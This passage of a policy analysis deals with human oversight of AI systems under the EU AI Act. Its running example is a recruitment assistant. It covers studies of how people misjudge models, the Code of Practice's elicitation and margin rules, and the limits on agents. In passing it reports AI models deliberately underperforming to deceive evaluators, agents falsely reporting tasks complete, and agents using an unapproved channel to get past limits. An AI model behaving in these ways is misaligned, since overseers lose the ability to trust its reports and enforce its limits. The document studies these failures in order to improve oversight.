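Vafa and colleagues also prove that a better model can do worse in practice if people choose what to use it for. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be correct. If a user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, a third of the answers will be wrong.

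The researchers then compared people's expectations with the real answers of eight models. When mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When a mistake counted 99 times as much as a missed opportunity, they fitted GPT-4 worst. The second result is weak because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores depend almost entirely on questions the models got wrong, and they imply that people gave every model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The comparison also relied on BERT's estimates of what people would think. The safer conclusion is that people were poor at anticipating the failures of any of these models.

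### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al.) reports the best-known experiment on uneven competence, conducted in 2023 with 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do, and it is "jagged" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides.

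Each consultant worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. About half developed a new shoe in 18 steps that pretests had shown GPT-4 could do. The others recommended which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet for this task looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

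| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The coherence scores are the most worrying result for oversight. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the arguments of consultants who used GPT-4 as more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who reviewed only the finished text could have found the worse advice more convincing.

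The prompting overview is a rare test of training. It helped slightly where GPT-4 was strong but seemed to do harm where the model was weak, though the difference between 70.6% and 60% could be due to chance (p = 0.08) and the brand task was a single case. Still, the overview taught people how to get good results from the tool, not when to distrust it, and training for overseers could easily have the same gap.

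GPT-4 is old now, and a current model might well solve the brand task. *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, an article by one of the researchers in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that even in 2023 it was hard to find a suitable task on which consultants would consistently beat GPT-4. But newer models are uneven too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%. The recruiter probably wouldn't guess this from watching such a model summarise a complicated career.

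### Does better information help?

More recent experiments suggest that people can cope with a system that performs unevenly if the pattern of its failures is easy to see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten of an AI tool's attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants saw a summary of the results and then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

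The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids ($0.23 and $0.25, respectively) did not differ significantly. They suggest that it matters how clearly users perceive a tool's limits, as well as whether those limits match their expectations. For example, people know what a calculator can do even though it is nothing like a person.

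This conflicts somewhat with the parenting study and with *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Participants in the train experiments rated an AI meant to spot people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed a barely visible person, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. The results may differ because the diagram study made both patterns equally obvious. If so, a limitation that the recruiter can turn into a simple rule, such as "check every scanned CV yourself", should be more useful to her than an average accuracy figure.

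The diagram study also shows how weakly people respond to an error rate. Someone indifferent to risk should bid $0.45 if they expect a 90% chance of success and $0.25 if they expect 50%. Participants who had seen one failure in ten bid $0.27 on average, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. The difference was in the right direction, but it was 6 cents instead of 20. This may be partly because participants had to write the prompts themselves and doubted their own skill.

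Descriptions of a system's general strength have a more lasting effect. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models and a page rating its reasoning, speed and creativity. For two-thirds of them, the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were using. Before they started, people given an inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, and those given a modest one rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close, even though the people given inflated descriptions had weaker models on average.

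The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used, not on its description. But it did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how confident they felt using it. An outdated description could therefore still influence the recruiter after months of use, for instance if the supplier has replaced the model.

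Experience with AI can make people's misjudgements of it worse. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using AI makes them overestimate more.

None of these experiments tested a document like the one Article 13 requires. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes similar documents, plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper does not test it.

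### Agents are harder to predict

The overseer of an agent has to predict a whole series of actions. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants completed simple tasks with commercial agents but generally did not know what would happen when they sent a prompt. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole task. Others did not understand when or why they had to take over. An overseer who doesn't understand that will struggle to intervene at the right moment.

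The recruiter might ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work produced better estimates. A provider that wants to display such a forecast should first compare it with real results.

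### The ability nobody expects

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Wrong beliefs about a system can cause either. In a theoretical model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the success rate is 70% may delegate too much, and one who believes it is 60% may do too much by hand.

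People also underuse systems because they don't know what the systems can do. In interviews reported in *Offloading Score* (2026), two people who had relied little on an AI tool said they would have used it more if they had known about the abilities the researchers then showed them. Two interviews are thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

Some researchers consider under-reliance less serious than over-reliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) focuses on over-reliance partly because a health worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on her training and colleagues. If she accepts a wrong one, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

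That argument is convincing for advice, but it does not cover the kind of latent capability that should worry an overseer. If the recruiter does not know that the assistant can infer an illness, the main problem is that she fails to guard against this ability, not that she misses a chance to use it. She accepts a ranking that she would have questioned had she known. So underestimating what the system can do may lead her to trust its output too much. Studies that count only how often people accept or reject advice would record this as over-reliance and could miss its cause.

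### How to test an overseer

To make up for the limits of checklists, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly. Organisations could also compare several oversight designs and keep the best.

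Such tests need time and people with experience in psychology or user research. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after an update or a change of staff. The paper therefore suggests combining the two approaches, using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. It also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. The paper has no data of its own, but this warning seems right because "properly" is such a vague word.

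Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding guide to human oversight that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice it and enter the correct one. Deployers would use the mode before launch and in training. AESIA wants it restricted to test environments, because a planted error in real use could harm someone.

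The agency also recommends training everyone who works with the system and then assessing what they have learned, with special attention to new versions. It suggests giving overseers plain-language information on the system's accuracy and on how consistently it treats similar cases.

The guide covers Article 14(4)(a) only briefly. AESIA writes that overseers must understand capabilities and limitations "in detail", which is arguably more than the Act requires, and refers providers to its separate guide on transparency. It recommends the forced errors for point (b), on automation bias. A recruiter could pass that test by checking everything carefully, without knowing where the assistant tends to fail.

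A test of understanding should therefore also ask her to predict. The software firm could combine four exercises:

| Exercise | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The recruiter reviews 20 wrong rankings mixed with 80 correct ones | Whether she catches errors without rejecting good rankings |
| Before seeing each result, she estimates how likely the assistant is to get it right | Whether she knows where it is strong and weak |
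| She compares two applications that differ only in a hint of illness, with different scores | Whether she would notice an effect that the instructions do not mention |
| She says which of ten requests the assistant could carry out with its current connections | Whether she underestimates what it can do |

The third exercise works even if the assistant has no such ability, because the firm can make up the scores. The firm can therefore use it to test how well she watches for abilities that nobody has found yet, but only kinds that someone has imagined. The exercise is also easier than her real job, where applications do not arrive in matched pairs.

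The results for one person would be imprecise. If she catches 16 of the 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. She may also be more alert than usual because she knows it is a test.

### Would trained specialists do better?

A defender of the Act could reply that most of these participants were members of the public using a tool that was new to them. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, and the recruiter will use one system for one job over several years.

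Expertise in the subject is not enough to form correct expectations of a system. The consultants were highly qualified, the brand task resembled their normal work, and their bonuses partly depended on the result. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate because the radiologists weighted them incorrectly.

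However, the consultants had little chance to learn where GPT-4 fails. Practice on a narrow task should help, and the delegation experiment gives this some support: a majority of participants in both groups had found the best division of work after 60 rounds. The defender is probably right about overseers who repeat the same task and soon learn whether the system was correct, such as a doctor who checks insulin doses and can see the patient's next blood values.

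The recruiter gets much less feedback. She can see how the people she hired turn out, but she will never learn whether an applicant the assistant ranked near the bottom would have been good at the job. Years of practice could make her quick and confident without making her any better at spotting good applicants who were ranked too low. The supermarket chain would have to create this feedback itself, for instance by having a second recruiter assess a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores.

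## What could serve oversight better than a fixed description?

A provider can replace the fixed description with one that states the test conditions, leaves a margin for error and expires when the system changes. It can also restrict what the system may do, so that fewer undiscovered abilities can cause harm. The table lists six such practices.

| Practice | Unknown abilities it helps with | Main cost |
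|---|---|---|
| Reporting results as a range, with the effort behind them | Abilities that appear with other prompts, tools or budgets | Much more testing |
| Adding a safety margin | Stronger forms of an ability that tests have already found | Restrictions on some systems that were safe |
| Repeating tests on set triggers | Abilities that arrive with a change or that better methods reveal | Recurring tests |
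| Versioning the whole configuration | None directly, but it stops people from applying old results to a changed system | Records and old versions to maintain |
| Limiting connections and permissions | Undiscovered abilities that need access to do harm | Lost usefulness |
| Reviewing an agent's plans or setting its rules before it acts | Abilities that show up in a plan or in a pattern of actions | The overseer's time |

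### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) contains the most detailed EU rules on elicitation, margins and updates. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act's rules on models, and the Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026.

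The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning roughly the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely across the EU market. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter explicitly excludes AI systems, so it might bind the supplier of the model inside the recruitment assistant but not the software firm that built the assistant.

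The firm may not see much of the supplier's evidence either. The supplier sends its *Model Report*, which documents the risk assessment, to the Commission's AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A separate chapter on transparency commits suppliers to keeping their model documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on the model.

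Still, the firm can borrow the methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

### Report a range and the effort behind it

Suppose the software firm writes 500 test applications, each with a clue to an illness, and checks whether the assistant can name the illness. Instead of stating that the assistant "cannot infer health conditions", the firm could publish results like those below, which are invented for this example.

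| Conditions | Effort | Illness named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | One run per application | 0% |
| Direct question about health | 50 wordings | 0%, because the assistant refused |
| Prompts designed to avoid the refusal | Two testers for ten days | 4% |
| The same prompts with ten times the token budget | Two more days | 8% |
| With web search connected | Not tested | Not known |

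The range shows the supermarket chain that the assistant can infer illnesses to some extent, though its safeguards usually suppress this ability. It also shows that connecting web search would take the assistant outside the tested conditions.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must minimise two risks: that their tests fail to bring out an ability, and that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The examples of suitable methods include adapting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, the testers must match:

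- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario
- the expected context of use, including the scaffolds and tools in planned products, and in known products built on similar models if the signatory cannot rule out a similar use.

In the Model Report, signatories must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and compare scores across model versions and test settings. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that a reader can check, for example, whether a low score came from refusals rather than wrong answers. The Code requires signatories to explain their uncertainties about how people will use the model, but it does not clearly require a list of untested conditions. The software firm should include one so that a deployer knows which changes to avoid.

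The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. These practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons-related tests, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

Small providers will struggle with the cost. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of a systemic risk, and expects testers to have a relevant PhD, three years of experience or similar qualifications. Two testers who spent 20 days on each of five risks would need 200 working days between them, nearly a year's work for one person. Small and medium-sized signatories may shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, but the Code does not lower the standard of elicitation for them.

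A small firm can save effort by starting with automated tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among large AI developers, explains that these tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture. Tests with experts or ordinary users take longer and provide stronger evidence. The software firm could run automated tests for many abilities and pay for experts only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the system infers illnesses.

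The other problem is length. Testing thirty abilities under five sets of conditions produces 150 results, which no recruiter will read. She needs only the results that affect her work, perhaps in two sentences: "A determined user can sometimes get the assistant to name an applicant's illness. Do not connect web search." The full results can go in the technical documentation.

Even a wide range covers only abilities that someone thought to test. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model to find unexpected behaviours and the boundaries of its capabilities. This can reveal an ability that nobody anticipated, but testers cannot know when they have explored enough.

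### Leave a margin for what the testers missed

With a safety margin, a provider acts before the measured ability reaches the level it considers unacceptable. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to define measurable *risk tiers* based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

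- the sources of risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because of weak elicitation, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards may fail, because someone circumvents or switches them off.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not set its size, and signatories have to give details in the Model Report. This flexibility is reasonable because elicitation gaps vary greatly between tasks, but it allows a company under commercial pressure to argue for a small margin.

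The reference to past accuracy suggests a way to calculate one. Suppose the software firm has decided to remove the assistant's text box if users could get it to name illnesses in 10% of the test applications. With earlier versions, later testing raised the firm's first results by a factor of up to 1.5. The firm should then act at:

10% / 1.5 = about 6.7%

The assistant's best result was 8%, so the firm should remove the text box now, even though that is still below the 10% limit. Some recruiters would then lose a useful feature because of an ability that might never have reached the limit.

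This calculation gives no margin when the score is zero, since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. It also assumes that future gaps will resemble past ones, so it gives little protection against an ability that appears abruptly. A margin is therefore most useful for an ability that testers have found and measured and expect others to elicit more strongly.

### Repeat the tests when something changes

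The Code combines frequent cheap tests with less frequent full assessments. The table summarises Measures 1.2 and 7.6.

| Event | What the signatory must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point chosen by the signatory, based for example on elapsed time, computation, user access or new tools | Run a lighter evaluation, such as an automated test | At the trigger point |
| A deliberate change that materially undermines the reasons for considering the model safe enough | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Before the changed model reaches the market |
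| Other grounds for doubting those reasons, such as a serious incident or much better test methods | Carry out the same assessment and update | Within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, and the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | Provide an updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one that has already passed an assessment. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally.

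These rules handle latent capabilities better than the Act's concept of substantial modification, which depends on a change to the system. Under the Code, a better test method can require an update even if the model has not changed. Measure 7.2 also requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. The software firm could copy this by adding expiry conditions to its instructions for use: "This description no longer applies if the model changes, if you add a connection, or after 1 March."

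Running full tests after every event would take more staff than the firm could afford. If the supplier updates its model every month and the chain adds a connection every quarter, that makes 16 events a year. At 200 working days for each full round, the tests would occupy about 15 people full time. A one-day automated test after each event, plus one full round a year, would take 216 working days.

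One quick test is the Frontier Model Forum's *relative capability assessment*. If a new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe, it probably poses no greater risk. But the Forum warns that models with similar general scores may differ in a narrow area that matters for a particular risk. The firm should therefore include its illness test in the quick round, because a general benchmark would probably not reveal a small improvement at guessing illnesses.

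### How the FDA handles announced changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system for approving some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Manufacturers can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply to market a device. As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains, the plan has three parts:

- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
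- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make significant changes later without a new marketing submission each time, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and issued a new version in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

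The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance follows a similar idea. The FDA's approach is a more useful model because the manufacturer has to explain, before making a change, how it will test it. For the recruitment assistant, a plan might read: "When the supplier updates the model, we will rerun our test applications. We will release the update only if agreement with experienced recruiters is at least 83% overall and has not fallen by more than 3 points for any age group." The firm would need more data to apply this plan, because with 60 applicants over fifty it can measure the agreement rate for that group only to within 9 points. Narrowing this to 3 points would take about 550 applicants.

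The comparison has limits. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of recruitment tools do the conformity assessment themselves. Medical devices also tend to have a narrow purpose, such as finding one kind of fracture, so the manufacturer can specify most of what a change might affect. A plan for a general-purpose model can set rules for measuring known functions after an update, but it cannot list the new abilities the update will bring.

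### Give every configuration a version number

A description can stay accurate if it applies only to one recorded configuration. For the recruitment assistant, the record would cover the model version, standing instructions, scaffold, connections, memory settings and permissions. The assistant's software could compare the running configuration with this record and warn the recruiter if they differ: "You are using version 4.2 with an added connection that the description does not cover."

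The Code takes a similar approach to models. Its glossary treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version of the same model, and the Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ.

The firm has to limit the number of configurations it supports. Three model versions, two memory settings and ten optional connections already allow 6,144 combinations. The firm might test five and describe only those. The chain could still choose another combination, but would know that the firm's results do not cover it.

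Memory is harder to version because it changes with every application. If each new note created a new version, the recruiter would see warnings all day and soon ignore them. The firm could instead treat the memory settings as part of the version and periodically test saved copies of the memory, as Nannini and colleagues recommend for agents that drift.

Versioning also depends on the supplier. If the supplier changed the model without notice, the firm's version number would be wrong, so their agreement should guarantee a fixed model version for a set period. However, staying on an old version can delay improvements and security fixes.

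A version number helps a firm respond when someone discovers an ability in its system, though it does not reveal any abilities by itself. If testers find that version 4.2 can infer illnesses from handwriting in scanned CVs, the firm can see which customers use that version and warn them the same day.

### Limit what the system can reach

Restricting the assistant's permissions can protect applicants from abilities that nobody knows it has. If it has no access to sickness records, it cannot copy them into a ranking. If it can only draft emails, it cannot send an applicant a rejection by mistake. The overseer can rely on these limits without knowing what the model could do without them.

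The limit has to be in software that the model cannot change. An instruction such as "do not search for applicants online" only makes a search less likely, whereas removing the internet connection blocks that route. Even then, other routes may remain, like the unapproved channel that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack. The provider therefore has to test the limits and monitor whether they keep working.

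Every restriction removes something useful, as these examples show:

| Restriction | What the recruiter can worry about less | What the chain loses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads only the application and the job description | What it might find out about applicants elsewhere | Automatic checks of licences and former employers |
| A person has to send every email | Whether it might reject or mislead an applicant on its own | Much of the time saved on routine messages |
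| It receives only structured facts, such as qualifications and dates | What it might infer from an applicant's writing style | The ability to recognise unusual but relevant experience |

Only the last restriction addresses the assistant's ability to infer an illness from an applicant's phrasing, because that ability doesn't depend on any connection. But the restriction gives up the main advantage of a language model over older recruitment software, which is that it can read free text. Even with the restriction, a career break in a list of dates may still suggest an illness.

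A sensible provider would start with few permissions and add each one only when its benefit justifies testing it. The Code lists a similar safeguard for models, in which a company first gives access to vetted users and then widens it gradually based on monitoring results.

### Review an agent's plans before it acts

An overseer can also review an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The plan may reveal an ability she did not know about, such as searching an applicant's old employment records, in time for her to stop the agent from using it.

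In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how user involvement in an AI agent's planning and execution affected trust and results. They tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results. But it did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, probably because wrong plans often looked plausible. It also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks.

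At two minutes per plan, reviewing plans for 20,000 applications a year would take the supermarket chain about 667 hours, or around four months of full-time work. A plan also may not show the ability that matters. The recruiter would probably approve a step called "assess the applicant's reliability" without realising that the agent would do this by inferring an illness.

### Set an agent's rules in advance

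Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose an alternative that does not require approval of every plan. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing only overall results can come too late to prevent harm. In *anticipatory oversight*, a person specifies the conditions under which the agent may act, lets it work, then inspects what it did and revises the conditions. Baum and colleagues call these conditions a *normative agenda*. It has four parts, illustrated here for a hiring agent:

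| Part of the agenda | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find suitable applicants for store jobs, and put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | Read applications and draft emails, but never reject anyone or search for applicants online |
| Considerations | Health must not affect a ranking, and people returning from a career break deserve a fair assessment |
| Escalation triggers | Hand over to the recruiter if an application mentions an illness, or if the shortlisting rate for any age group falls by 5 points |

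The inspection covers patterns as well as single decisions. In the paper's main example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week she finds that the agent has disproportionately turned down students who asked for supervision. She had never written down that students have priority, so she adds this to the agenda. A recruiter could similarly discover that the hiring agent keeps postponing interviews with applicants who can only work mornings.

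Baum and colleagues connect this to Article 14(4)(a). In their reading, the "unexpected performance" that overseers must be able to detect may, with agents, become visible only across many actions. A person must therefore be able to use the agent's records to compare such patterns with the agenda, and even a very large number of explanations is not enough if no one can read them.

A rule about outcomes has one main advantage for unknown abilities, which is that it does not have to specify the means. "Health must not affect a ranking" covers an illness that the agent infers from phrasing, a photograph or a source nobody thought of. The recruiter can write this rule without knowing what the agent can do. But the agent may not follow it, and she may not notice. If an inferred illness slightly lowers a few applicants' scores, the records may show no clear pattern.

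Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless technical measures make the agent follow it. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven ways agents failed in live tests, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. They argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until an agent can represent the agenda properly, produce records that people can inspect and adopt revisions reliably. They leave open whether using an agent without these abilities would also violate Article 14, since the article's requirements depend on the case.

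The approach would also take up some of the hours that the agent was supposed to save the recruiter, and it can turn into a formality. A chain could write an impressive agenda, schedule monthly inspections and change nothing. Baum and colleagues recognise this danger and say employers have to treat the time for inspection as essential.

It is less clear who has to answer for the agenda. Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer sets it, and they leave open whether writing one could count as a substantial modification that turns the deployer into a provider. In their view, the person in charge must be ready to explain and justify the agenda after any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she made no mistake. But their analysis covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It does not extend to organisations that divide the work, such as the supermarket chain,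 where managers would probably write the agenda, the IT department would configure it and the recruiter would inspect the results.
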